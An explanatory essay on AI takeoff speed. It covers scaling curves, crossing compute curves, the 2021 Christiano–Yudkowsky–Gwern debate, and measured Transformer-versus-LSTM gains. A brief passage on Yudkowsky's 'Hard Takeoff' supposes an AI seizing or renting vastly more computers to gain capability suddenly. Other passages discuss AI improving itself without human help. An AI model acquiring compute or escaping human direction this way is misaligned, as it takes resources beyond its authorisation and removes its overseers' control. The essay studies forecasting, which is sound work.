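# Scaling curves and takeoff speed: whether AI progress jumps, and what compute budgets say about it

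## What do "scaling curve", "discontinuity" and "hard takeoff" mean?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum that hosted much of the debate, defines the end point as a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization. A hard takeoff happens too quickly for society to respond. A gradual takeoff has years of visible and economically important steps before the end point. Many writers call these "fast" and "slow" takeoff, and some call them "hard" and "soft".

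Whether to expect gradual progress or a jump depends partly on how AI methods respond to computing power. Nearly all modern methods improve when developers train them with more of it, but at different rates, so a method that does badly with little computing power can be the best available with a lot. If researchers discovered such a method late, when large computers were already running, progress might jump. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave rough numbers for that possibility in a 2021 exchange with the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the pseudonymous writer Gwern.

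### Compute and the scaling law

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. To train a language model, a developer runs text through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. A network with 29 million parameters that reads 40 tokens per parameter reads 1.16 billion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 29 million × 1.16 billion, or about 2 × 10^17 FLOP.

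That is roughly the top of the range in the experiments of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The final set of experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Commercial models are much bigger. The paper uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the budget of a notable model in 2023, on a trend that rises 4.1-fold a year, which implies about 3 × 10^18 FLOP for 2017. The largest runs are well above that trend, at about 10^26 FLOP according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought. The frontier is almost nine orders of magnitude above the laboratory experiments, so using those experiments to predict frontier results means extrapolating across that distance.

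What compute buys, in the first place, is a lower loss. The loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token: the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. A loss of 4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% on the right token, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. When researchers plot the loss of well-tuned models against their training compute, they get a scaling curve, and it usually lies close to this formula:

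L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a sets its steepness. Subtracting E from L and plotting the result against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −a.

For the web text in their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues find an E close to 1.9, and other teams' fits on similar data range from about 1.7 to 2.0. E depends on the text rather than the method, so two methods that learn from the same text differ only in the second term.

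Suppose E is 2, A is 200 and a is 0.1. At 10^20 FLOP, C^(−0.1) is 0.01, so the second term is 200 × 0.01 = 2 and the loss is 4. Ten times more compute lowers the second term to 1.59 and the loss to 3.59. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about a fifth of the remaining reducible error, and halving that error takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.05, halving it would take about a million times as much.

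### Two curves that cross

Now give that method a rival. The established method has A = 20 and a = 0.05, with the same E of 2. It has a lower starting height and a shallower slope. (Both sets of numbers are invented, and the exponents are further apart than those researchers have measured for real architectures.)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Compute-equivalent gain of the new method |
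|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 4.52 | 5.17 | 0.1 |
| 10^20 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 3.59 | 3.26 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 3.26 | 2.80 | 100 |
| 10^26 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1,000 |

A team that compared the two methods at 10^18 FLOP would have good reason to drop the new one. The curves meet at 10^20 FLOP, the crossover point, and beyond it the new method has the lower loss by a growing margin.

The last column shows the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method uses divided by the compute a new method needs to match it. The old method reaches a loss of 3.26 with 10^24 FLOP and the new one with 10^22, so the gain at 10^24 is 100. A gain below 1 means the new method needs more compute, as it does at 10^18. Earlier work mostly treated the gain as a single multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute, f(C). The new method with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as the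 old one with C.

For the invented pair, setting 20·C^(−0.05) equal to 200·D^(−0.1), where D is the compute the new method needs, gives D = 10^10·C^0.5. The gain is C/D = C^0.5/10^10, which grows tenfold with every hundredfold increase in C. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. On logarithmic axes, the two curves are parallel lines when the gain is constant and lines that spread apart when it grows.

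Forethought contrasts a method that gives a twofold gain at both 10^15 and 10^25 FLOP with one whose gain grows from twofold to a thousandfold between those budgets. One small experiment is enough to measure a constant gain. If the gain depends on scale, the same experiment gives an accurate result for its own budget but little information about the frontier, and only a series of runs at different sizes will show the trend.

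If an old method stops improving at some loss and a new method goes lower, no amount of compute lets the old one catch up, so the gain at that lower loss is undefined or, loosely, infinite. The size of a gain also depends on the reference method, which always has to be named. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) with an added feature called mixture-of-experts. The gain of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers displaced, but stays at two when the same models are measured against Transformers without the feature. A reported "rate of algorithmic progress" can therefore partly reflect growth in compute when the reference is an old method.

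### Jumps and steep curves

Crossing curves do not by themselves make progress jump. Suppose compute grows steadily and researchers adopt the new method as soon as the frontier reaches 10^20 FLOP. The gain at that moment is exactly 1, so the loss begins to fall faster but does not drop suddenly. If instead nobody tries the new method until the frontier reaches 10^26 FLOP, a thousandfold gain arrives in one step.

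In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological forecasting, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some metric well above its earlier trend. The size of the jump is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to reach the same level. For example, AI Impacts finds a jump of a little over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a thousandfold gain is also a jump of about five years, or less if other improvements to the methods were already adding to the trend. AI Impacts considers jumps of more than ten years rare across technologies and had verified only about five.

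The measure requires judgment about how to extend the old trend and which cases to count. AI Impacts leaves out cases where a metric starts from zero, because the first scooter of a given brand would count as an infinite but uninteresting jump in the number of those scooters. The choice of metric matters even more. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though both are the usual tripling.

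AI capability can rise fast without a jump. In the simplest model of an AI that helps to improve AI, its capability K grows at a rate proportional to K^r. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how growth depends on r. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, K approaches infinity at a definite date, though some limit would presumably stop a real system from getting that far.

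If r = 2, K starts at 1 and the vertical line is ten years away, K reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, and 10 after nine. It passes 100 about five weeks before the end of the tenth year and 1,000 about four days before. The curve never jumps, and one equation describes all of it. AI Impacts therefore says that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would not strictly be a discontinuity, though people living through it might not be able to tell the difference.

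*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts a sudden step in the rate of improvement as a discontinuity, as well as a step in capability. By that definition the prompt switch at 10^20 FLOP is discontinuous, because the slope doubles at once, but by AI Impacts' measure the jump at the switch is zero. The essay also quotes Christiano's version of continuity, in which AI is one more acceleration in a world economy whose growth has been speeding up for millennia.

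### Definitions of takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's summary for AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scale is hard to apply because people disagree about when a takeoff starts and ends.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff* describes hard takeoff as the result of an AI rewriting its own methods of thinking, so that each improvement makes it better at finding the next. The essay compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, so that wealth compounds instead of growing in a straight line. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to peter out quickly or to go "FOOM", and thought diminishing returns were unlikely to have exactly the right strength to produce a rise at a pace humans could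 follow.

A reader objected under the essay that the growth rate in the compounding equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate "fast" from "slow". The objection has force, because in the K^r model growth neither stops nor explodes for any r in the broad range between 0 and 1. An r of exactly 1 does look like a coincidence, and a loop would need it to keep growing at the steady exponential rate people are used to.

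The essay also lists ways an AI could gain capability suddenly without self-improvement. For example, an AI that took over or rented thousands of times more computers would quickly move far to the right along its existing scaling curve. Yudkowsky compared this to piling up uranium, where the atoms behave as before but the reaction sustains itself past a certain mass.

In February 2018, Christiano published a definition of slow takeoff that was meant to be checkable against statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an upheaval, though one with an obvious intermediate stage. Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product for past exceptions to this pattern, in which output doubled over some number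 of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, based on sparser records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

A more recent measure is the share of work that AI can do. According to the review *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. The reviewer compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

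These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same history. This example adapts a calculation from the discussion under *A "Slow Takeoff" Might Still Look Fast*. Suppose human workers produce 100 units a year, and AI systems, which can replace them perfectly, produce an amount that quadruples every year. When AI output reaches 50, the total is 150. A year later AI output is 200 and the total is 300, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before AI output reached 50, it was 0.2 and the total was barely above 100, so the economy grew by only half in those four years. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

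Yet AI output grew exponentially throughout, with no discontinuity. It took five years to go from 0.2 units to 200, which would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale if output can stand in for ability. The example also doesn't require AI to improve itself, since more chips might account for all of the growth. If AI output tripled each year instead, total output would go from about 101 to 200 in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and a little ordinary growth in the human part would make the takeoff slow.

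The curve with r = 2 gives the reverse result. If world output followed it, output would double between year 2 and year 6, and the first one-year doubling would run from year 8 to year 9. That takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, even though output would go from 100 to 1,000 times its starting level in about 33 days. The test measures how much warning economic growth provides and doesn't limit how fast output can grow afterwards.

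## What did Christiano, Yudkowsky and Gwern disagree about in 2021?

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a group chat for several days. Ajeya Cotra, who had built a model that forecasts AI from the amount of compute it would need, took part in much of the discussion. The participants published the transcripts later that year, and Gwern challenged one of Christiano's remarks in the comments.

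Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that AI would eventually improve far faster than people could follow, but they disagreed about what would happen first. Christiano expected years of large and growing economic effects, from methods that get better in fairly predictable steps. Yudkowsky thought a new idea could carry AI over a threshold with little economic warning. Gwern and Christiano disagreed about a narrower question, whether the switch from LSTMs to Transformers had already been a jump of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. In reply, Christiano described what kind of jump would cause a hard takeoff.

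### Precursors and thresholds

Christiano had argued in 2018 that a slightly worse AI will come before an extremely intelligent one and change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) began with this argument on 14 September. Yudkowsky accepted that precursors would come first, but not that their effects would be nearly as large. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the technology of the human brain but less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Physicists experimented with nuclear systems before the first reactor went critical, but those systems produced hardly any net power.

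Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution never selected for usefulness in the human sense, so a small change to the brain could increase it sharply. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expected them to find the steps in between. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, since it gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution but doesn't derive a smooth curve. That criticism is fair, but Yudkowsky's examples show only that a small technical step can have a huge effect. Christiano's claim was about how often that happens in technologies that many people are trying to improve.

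Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the game of Go when they resumed on 20 and 21 September. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The best program from the AI company DeepMind was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, which put it 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Some of the lead came from extra hardware during play, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences at the top. Christiano settled on a lead of about ten years, which is around the level AI Impacts considers rare. Christiano attributed the lead to how few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did.

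They then applied the same question to self-improvement. Christiano asked how long a given AI would take to improve itself to a far superhuman level without human help, and expected that time to fall smoothly, perhaps halving each year. At first, human researchers would get there sooner, so nobody would bother leaving the work to the AI. Once AI-driven progress overtook human-driven progress, doublings of AI output that had taken a year would take six months, then three, and so on. If that pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into one year. Christiano considered this the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible, but thought it unlikely because it assumes that earlier AI had no physical effect on the economy.

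Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to do this in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. Christiano thought it would come years earlier. If the time needed halved every year, it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, and the two-year AI would have finished long before then. Yudkowsky doubted that there was a smooth curve at all. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could not do it even with a billion times longer to think. In Cotra's summary, both thought the time starts out infinite, but Yudkowsky expected it to drop to a small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then shrink.

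### More layers or more ideas

Yudkowsky thought that AI methods saturate. Researchers add compute to a technique until the returns fade, and further training helps only after somebody finds a new technique. He did not expect human-level AI to come from making GPT-3 bigger, which participants in the chat called "Stack More Layers". He thought it would take at least one more big idea, and perhaps two to four.

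Part of Yudkowsky's evidence was biological. An elephant's brain weighs three or four times as much as a human's. If size were enough, he argued, elephants or large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because a bigger brain is relatively less of a burden for a big animal. He concluded that the ancestors of humans must have had better neural algorithms, which gave them more intelligence for each added synapse. In scaling-curve terms, evolution produced a method with a better slope and then scaled it up.

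Christiano replied that brain size had grown at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, and that chimpanzees were already exceptional animals. The step from chimpanzee to human could then be mostly a matter of size. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument supported an algorithmic innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not necessarily a major one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky conceded that the model did not require one there in the same way. An innovation that comes early, while brains or computers are still small, leaves a long period of scaling afterwards, which is roughly how Christiano expected AI to develop.

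Yudkowsky and Christiano also read the history of deep learning differently. Yudkowsky's example of a big idea was the discovery of how to train networks with many layers without the training signal exploding or dying out. Christiano called that an accumulation of small ideas from different places, including shortcuts between layers, simpler activation functions and better starting values for the parameters. Christiano said that even the Transformer came from taking an LSTM with an added mechanism called attention and removing the LSTM.

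Christiano did not think that just adding layers would work forever. Some problems with a network appear only at large scale, and developers have to change the network to fix them. The most fundamental question seemed to Christiano to be whether such changes keep models on the existing scaling curve or save one or two orders of magnitude of compute, or whether they produce models that scale much better than their predecessors, as Yudkowsky expected.

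### Gwern's objection

Later that week Christiano said it would count in Yudkowsky's favour if larger models got stuck and a clever idea then made something dramatic happen. Christiano did not accept the Transformer as an example, because its effect was not that big. He estimated that an LSTM with up-to-date tuning needed about three times as much compute as a Transformer to model language equally well. He would have been surprised by an idea that made a method scale when it hadn't been scaling before.

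Gwern replied that the Transformer had made exactly that difference. Hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and published scaling curves showed that LSTMs did poorly beyond that size while Transformers kept improving. Gwern doubted that anyone could train an LSTM as large as GPT-3, and thought it would cost far more if they did.

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the same two curves. The gain could be threefold at one compute budget and much larger at a higher one, so Christiano's figure does not rebut Gwern's point about the slope. Yudkowsky was sceptical of the figure in the chat, and Christiano later noticed that the original Transformer paper seemed to report a hundredfold saving for English-to-German translation and about tenfold for English-to-French. He called those results surprising and counted them as evidence against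 the gradual view. A reader who recalculated them got anything from no saving to more than 300-fold, depending on the method of comparison.

### Christiano's three cases

Christiano answered Gwern by setting out three cases, which differ in where the old method stops improving and in how much compute is available when a better one arrives. His answer did not depend on the exact size of the Transformer's gain.

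**The old method stalls at the scale where research is already happening.** Christiano did not think this would cause a hard takeoff, even if it happened on the way to human-level AI. In this case, researchers are already using their largest computers when the old method stalls, so they have no large reserve of compute to put into a better one. Christiano did not explain his reasoning, but it fits the crossing curves, where switching methods near the crossover point causes no sudden drop in loss. The LSTM fits this case fairly well. By Gwern's own account, the usual networks of the time had fewer than 100 million parameters, so the field had not gone far past the stall.

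**The old methods stall far below the compute available.** In this scenario, people do research at 10^30 FLOP with methods that stop turning extra compute into better results at 10^25, and a new method then brings a speed-up of more than ten times. Christiano agreed that this would give a hard takeoff. It requires that nobody found the new method while budgets grew 100,000-fold from 10^25 to 10^30 FLOP. Christiano did not say whether 10^30 FLOP was the budget of one training run or of a whole body of research, or at what level of performance to measure the speed-up. A single run of that size would be about ten thousand times the largest today.

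**A modest improvement sets off a very rapid scale-up.** The new method only has to be good enough at first to make scaling worthwhile again. This can cause a hard takeoff only if research on human-level AI is using a small share of the world's compute and developers can quickly get much of the rest. If they were using 1%, they could scale up a hundredfold, which is more than three years of growth at the 4.1-fold annual rate. If they were already using a quarter, they could scale up at most fourfold, or about one year's growth.

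Christiano thought that most of the feasible scale-up would be over by the time it mattered, and that people who disagreed should bet on near-term compute budgets. Multiplying spending by a hundred is easy when the result is $1 million, harder when it is $100 million, and at $10 billion it happens only for the most important tasks. In the earlier conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano had guessed that computing hardware, software and research on them would make up 10–20% of the world economy by the time AI took over its own improvement. If so, even giving up all other production could increase the effort only five- to tenfold.

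Christiano estimated that developing transformative AI would cost around $10 trillion in total, including chip manufacturing and data centres. He thought a lower total would make a fast takeoff significantly more likely. Yudkowsky said that projects costing more than $50 billion would start to look a little more like Christiano's world, and that $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence for it. Their disagreement about spending matters for the scale-up case because a small industry has more room to grow suddenly.

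Gwern answered that the LSTM did belong with the serious cases, because recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, were not "a tweak or two away" from Transformers. Gwern said the field would have stalled without Transformers, and the longer it went without them, the more unused compute would have built up for someone to exploit. Christiano replied that nobody can directly observe what would have happened. He argued that attention was already a popular addition to LSTMs by the time the Transformer appeared, so a world without Transformers would require researchers to have missed attention or never thought of using it alone.

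Gwern's argument gives a reason to believe in the stall, but Christiano's condition also requires a gap between the stall and the available compute. In reality that gap was small. In Gwern's scenario, it would have been large only if nobody had found the missed idea for years while available compute kept growing.

Carl Shulman, another participant, thought that a leap of this kind at the time of an intelligence explosion would be a "separate, additional miracle". Shulman argued that feedback from AI into AI hardware and software can produce wildly accelerating progress on its own, so a prediction that an unprecedented algorithmic jump will happen at the same moment should be given much less probability. Rob Bensinger, also a participant, replied that the timing would not be a coincidence. An AI with general scientific ability could also do AI research, so general intelligence and the explosion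 have a common cause. This explains why human-level AI might start an explosion, but not why a very large algorithmic improvement should produce human-level AI, which Bensinger held as a separate belief about how intelligence works.

### Ten times less and ten times more

In the last conversation, on 24 September, they tried to find an event that would surprise one of them and not the other. Christiano said that in a few years even a clever innovation equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute would be very surprising. Yudkowsky expected more advances as big as the Transformer.

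To make this precise, they had to distinguish two ways a new method can be ten times better. It might match an old result with a tenth of the compute, or it might get a new result that the old method cannot match even with ten times as much. Yudkowsky thought the first would be more impressive, and Christiano agreed that it was much harder to achieve.

The invented curves that cross at 10^20 FLOP show why. If the frontier is 10^21 FLOP, the new method reaches a loss of 3.59 there, and the old method needs 10^22 FLOP, ten times as much compute, to catch up. The old method's loss at 10^21 FLOP is 3.78, which the new method can match with about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, saving only a factor of about three. The saving doesn't reach a factor of ten until the old result took 10^22 FLOP. Whenever the new curve is steeper, the factor of extra compute needed to catch up is larger than the factor saved on old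 results.

If the old method saturates, it may never catch up with the new one, even if the new one saves little on everything the old one could already do. Yudkowsky's view therefore implies that old methods will often fail to catch up, but not necessarily that new ones will save much on old results. Christiano's forecast was mainly about those savings. Both could be right about the events they had described and still disagree about takeoff, and Christiano admitted that this made it hard to find a bet for the next few years.

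Comparing old and new methods was also difficult in practice, because few people will spend ten times the cost of a large model to find out whether an outdated method can match it. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would release such comparisons for expensive models. Christiano expected the problem to shrink as experiments approached the limit of what anyone could afford, because nobody could then run a new method at ten times the scale of the old one.

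Christiano said it would be significant evidence against the gradual view if, within the next year, DeepMind could do machine translation with a tenth of the compute that Google Brain, another AI laboratory, needed. The discussion also covered other signs, such as a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis before AI had much effect on economic growth.

### Probabilities and timelines

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in the debate but still gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance in the comments, the same figure as in 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports it as about one in three. This estimate uses Christiano's economic test for a fast takeoff, which involves a four-year doubling of world output. Christiano gave only a 10–20% chance to the more abrupt kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined.

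Kokotajlo put the probability of a fast takeoff at 70% in the ordinary sense and about 85% by the economic test. Bensinger explained why Yudkowsky would consider a four-year doubling unlikely. Researchers would have to develop AI that could double the world economy but didn't lead to superintelligence within four years. Companies would also have to use it across many industries, and regulators would have to let them. Yudkowsky had raised the problem of regulation repeatedly in the chat, arguing that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when approval takes months. On this view, the economic test can indicate a fast takeoff partly because the economy is slow to adopt AI, regardless of the shape of the scaling curves.

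Kokotajlo also argued that a gradual takeoff is hard to reconcile with short timelines. If human-level AI is less than ten years away, there is little time for the world economy to double over four years first, or for the AI industry to grow so large that it can no longer quickly scale up its models by orders of magnitude. The premise of Christiano's scale-up case is that the industry can still do this, so anyone who expects human-level AI soon has to take that case more seriously. Kokotajlo found the arguments for short timelines more solid than those about takeoff speed, so he expected a faster takeoff.

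Christiano accepted much of this. He thought that if AI arrived within ten years, takeoff would be very fast, leaving no time for big, broad effects on the economy beforehand. Even then, his median estimate for the length of takeoff was about a year, and he thought it very likely to take more than two months. But he did not think the arguments for short timelines were solid enough to support a probability of 20% or more for AI within ten years.

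## How much did the Transformer improve on the networks before it?

Neither Christiano's threefold estimate nor Gwern's claim that LSTMs had stopped scaling was based on a full pair of compute curves for text. Gundlach and colleagues have since measured a pair, and their results support Gwern on the slope, since the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The advantage is about eightfold in small experiments and would reach hundreds or thousands at 2023 budgets if the curves stay straight that far. That is a very long extrapolation, and all of these figures depend on which older network is the reference.

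### How the two networks read a text

An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a text one token at a time and must represent everything it has read so far in a state, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, small layers called gates determine how much of the old state to erase, how much of the new token to add and how much of the result to use for the prediction. In "the keys that Maria left on the kitchen table are", the plural of "keys" can affect the verb only if that information is still in the state after seven more updates.

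A Transformer keeps a separate vector for every token. In *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the network computes three more vectors from each one: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query with the keys of the tokens before it, which gives one score per token, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The position then receives the weighted sum of the values. The word "keys" can therefore influence the verb in a single step, however many words lie between them.

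In a recurrent network, the path between two tokens grows with the distance between them, while with attention it has the same length at any distance. Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make long-range connections easier to learn. Attention compares all the tokens with one another, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, but it usually still needed less computation than recurrence for the sentences in translation systems of the time.

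This could affect the slope of the scaling curve as well as its height. A small model makes many of its errors on common words and nearby grammar, which either kind of network can learn. As those errors disappear, more of the remaining ones involve information further back in the text, which an LSTM has to compress into its state and preserve through many updates. Extra compute would then improve the LSTM less than the Transformer. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't predict specific exponents.

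A Transformer can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to finish each token before it starts the next. On graphics processors, which do thousands of operations in parallel, this saves a lot of time. The compute-equivalent gain is measured in operations, not hours, so it excludes this advantage.

### Comparisons from 2017 to 2021

The translation results that surprised Christiano come from a table in the Transformer paper that lists each system's training compute and BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations. The table shows why a reader's recheck gave such a wide range of compute savings.

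Translating from English to German, the smaller of two Transformers scored 27.3 with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The best earlier single model scored 26.0 with six times as much compute. Two earlier ensembles, which combine several separately trained models, scored 26.3 and 26.4 with 55 and 23 times as much. From English to French, the smaller Transformer scored 38.1, lower than every earlier system with a French result in the table, so its compute saving can't be calculated. The larger Transformer scored 41.8. The best earlier single model scored 40.6 with about five times as much compute as the larger Transformer, and the best ensemble scored 41.3 with 52 times as much.

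Most of these ratios understate how much compute the Transformer saved at equal quality, since it usually scored higher too. But the developers of the older systems were probably aiming for the best score rather than the lowest compute, which inflates the ratios. The Transformer used perhaps five times less compute than single models of its time, or even less, and the much larger ratios come from comparing it with ensembles.

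Gwern's main evidence on language modelling was a figure from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The figure compares LSTMs and Transformers by number of parameters, all trained on the same web text with 1,024 tokens of context. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context as well as the Transformers did but fell behind on later tokens, as one would expect if the LSTM's weakness is memory. The comparison doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain, because it holds parameters equal rather than compute.

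Gwern's other source did measure compute. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers to predict the next fragments of recorded speech, using up to 23,000 hours of voice commands from people's homes. The irreducible loss was the same for both, about 0.31. The scaling exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer. Halving the reducible loss therefore took 63.5 times as much compute for the LSTM and 33.7 times as much for the Transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, so the curves for speech cross within the range of sizes people train.

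Gwern applied these exponents to language. The speech models had almost reached their irreducible loss at about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, and GPT-3 used 36,400 times as much compute. If an LSTM and a Transformer start out equally efficient and both scale up by that factor, the LSTM ends up needing 6.38 times as much compute as the Transformer (6.6 without a rounding step). Gwern considered this a lower bound because the speech task was too easy to show the full difference. That reasoning isn't obviously right, since the exponents already describe only the error above the irreducible part. The assumption of equal starting efficiency matters more. Gwern concluded from the same curves that Transformers were already twice as efficient in the tested range, and starting with that advantage would make the final gain about 13.

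### An estimate from published models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected existing results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, rather than training new models. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, training data and publication date, which stands in for better methods. They concluded that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain.

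Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone gave a 7.2-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and a 6.6-fold gain at 10^22. The gain hardly changes over three orders of magnitude, mostly because of the method. The formula lets a Transformer lower the loss by a fixed proportion and gives both architectures the same scaling exponents, so the fit couldn't have shown a steeper curve for Transformers. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with other exponents, including ones that change over time, but these predicted held-out models about equally well, and the published results were too noisy to show which formula was right.

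They warned that they had not directly observed a 22,000-fold or even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, and that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scale. They did not claim that modern methods could make a tiny model as good as a large old one.

### The two curves, measured

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find where the 22,000 came from. (All their numbers here are from the November 2026 version of the paper, and earlier versions give different ones.) They first removed modern improvements, one at a time, from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A better activation function accounted for a factor of 1.17, a better way of encoding word positions for 1.44, and the Adam optimizer for 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent. The largest effect, 1.87, came from moving a normalization step to a different place in each layer. Learning-rate schedules made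 less than 5% difference.

Multiplying these factors together overstates the improvement. The separate effects of four components multiply to 3.55, but when the team reverted all four at once, to get something close to the 2017 Transformer, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold. The components of each design seem to work best together, so replacing a single part does more damage than replacing the whole set.

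The second group of experiments compared architectures at different scales. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All of them learned from the same web text, with 40 training tokens per parameter and sequences of 128 tokens. For each architecture, the team tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and used the trend to set the rate for the final runs. The fitted curves for reducible loss were:

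| Network | Coefficient A | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer, modern | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Nearly all of the change in the scaling exponent comes from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer. Six years of later improvements to the Transformer barely changed it.

At a loss of 5.3, which a modern Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the gain over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9, or 5.9 when the team compared individual training runs instead of the fitted curves. The gain rose to 29 and then to about 77 at higher budgets. For the small budget, the team multiplied 7.9 by rough factors from other studies for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts. The product, 75.8, is 290 times too small to explain Ho and colleagues' figure.

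At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching from the LSTM to the early Transformer gives an extrapolated 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data (Chinchilla scaling) contributes a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale contribute 2.6. The combined gain is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the change of architecture accounts for 72% of this gain. Together with Chinchilla scaling, whose gain also grows with compute, it accounts for 88%.

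The paper treats the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000, a factor of 6.5, as small enough to be explained by better data and minor innovations. But the 3,360 covers the 11 years from 2012, while Ho and colleagues' 22,000 starts in 2014. At one halving every eight months, 11 years would give about 93,000, so the gap over the same period is closer to a factor of 30.

### The gain function and the crossover point

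The fitted curves give the gain at any budget, by the same calculation as for the invented pair of methods. Setting the reducible loss of an LSTM with C FLOP equal to that of a modern Transformer with D FLOP gives:

39.7·C^(−0.067) = 86.2·D^(−0.093)

Solving for D gives D = 4,175·C^0.72, so the gain C/D is:

f(C) = C^0.28 / 4,175

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain for text by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. For speech, Droppo and Elibol's exponents give a factor of about 1.4, and the gain starts lower.

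The budget in this formula is the LSTM's. One can also fix the Transformer's budget and ask how much more compute an LSTM would need to match it. These are the two versions of "ten times better" that Christiano and Yudkowsky had to separate in 2021, and here they differ a lot:

| Budget (FLOP) | Compute the Transformer saves on an LSTM of this budget | Extra compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer of this budget |
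|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 10^15 | 3.7 times | 6.2 times |
| 10^17 | 14 times | 37 times |
| 10^19 | 49 times | 220 times |
| 10^22 | 340 times | 3,200 times |

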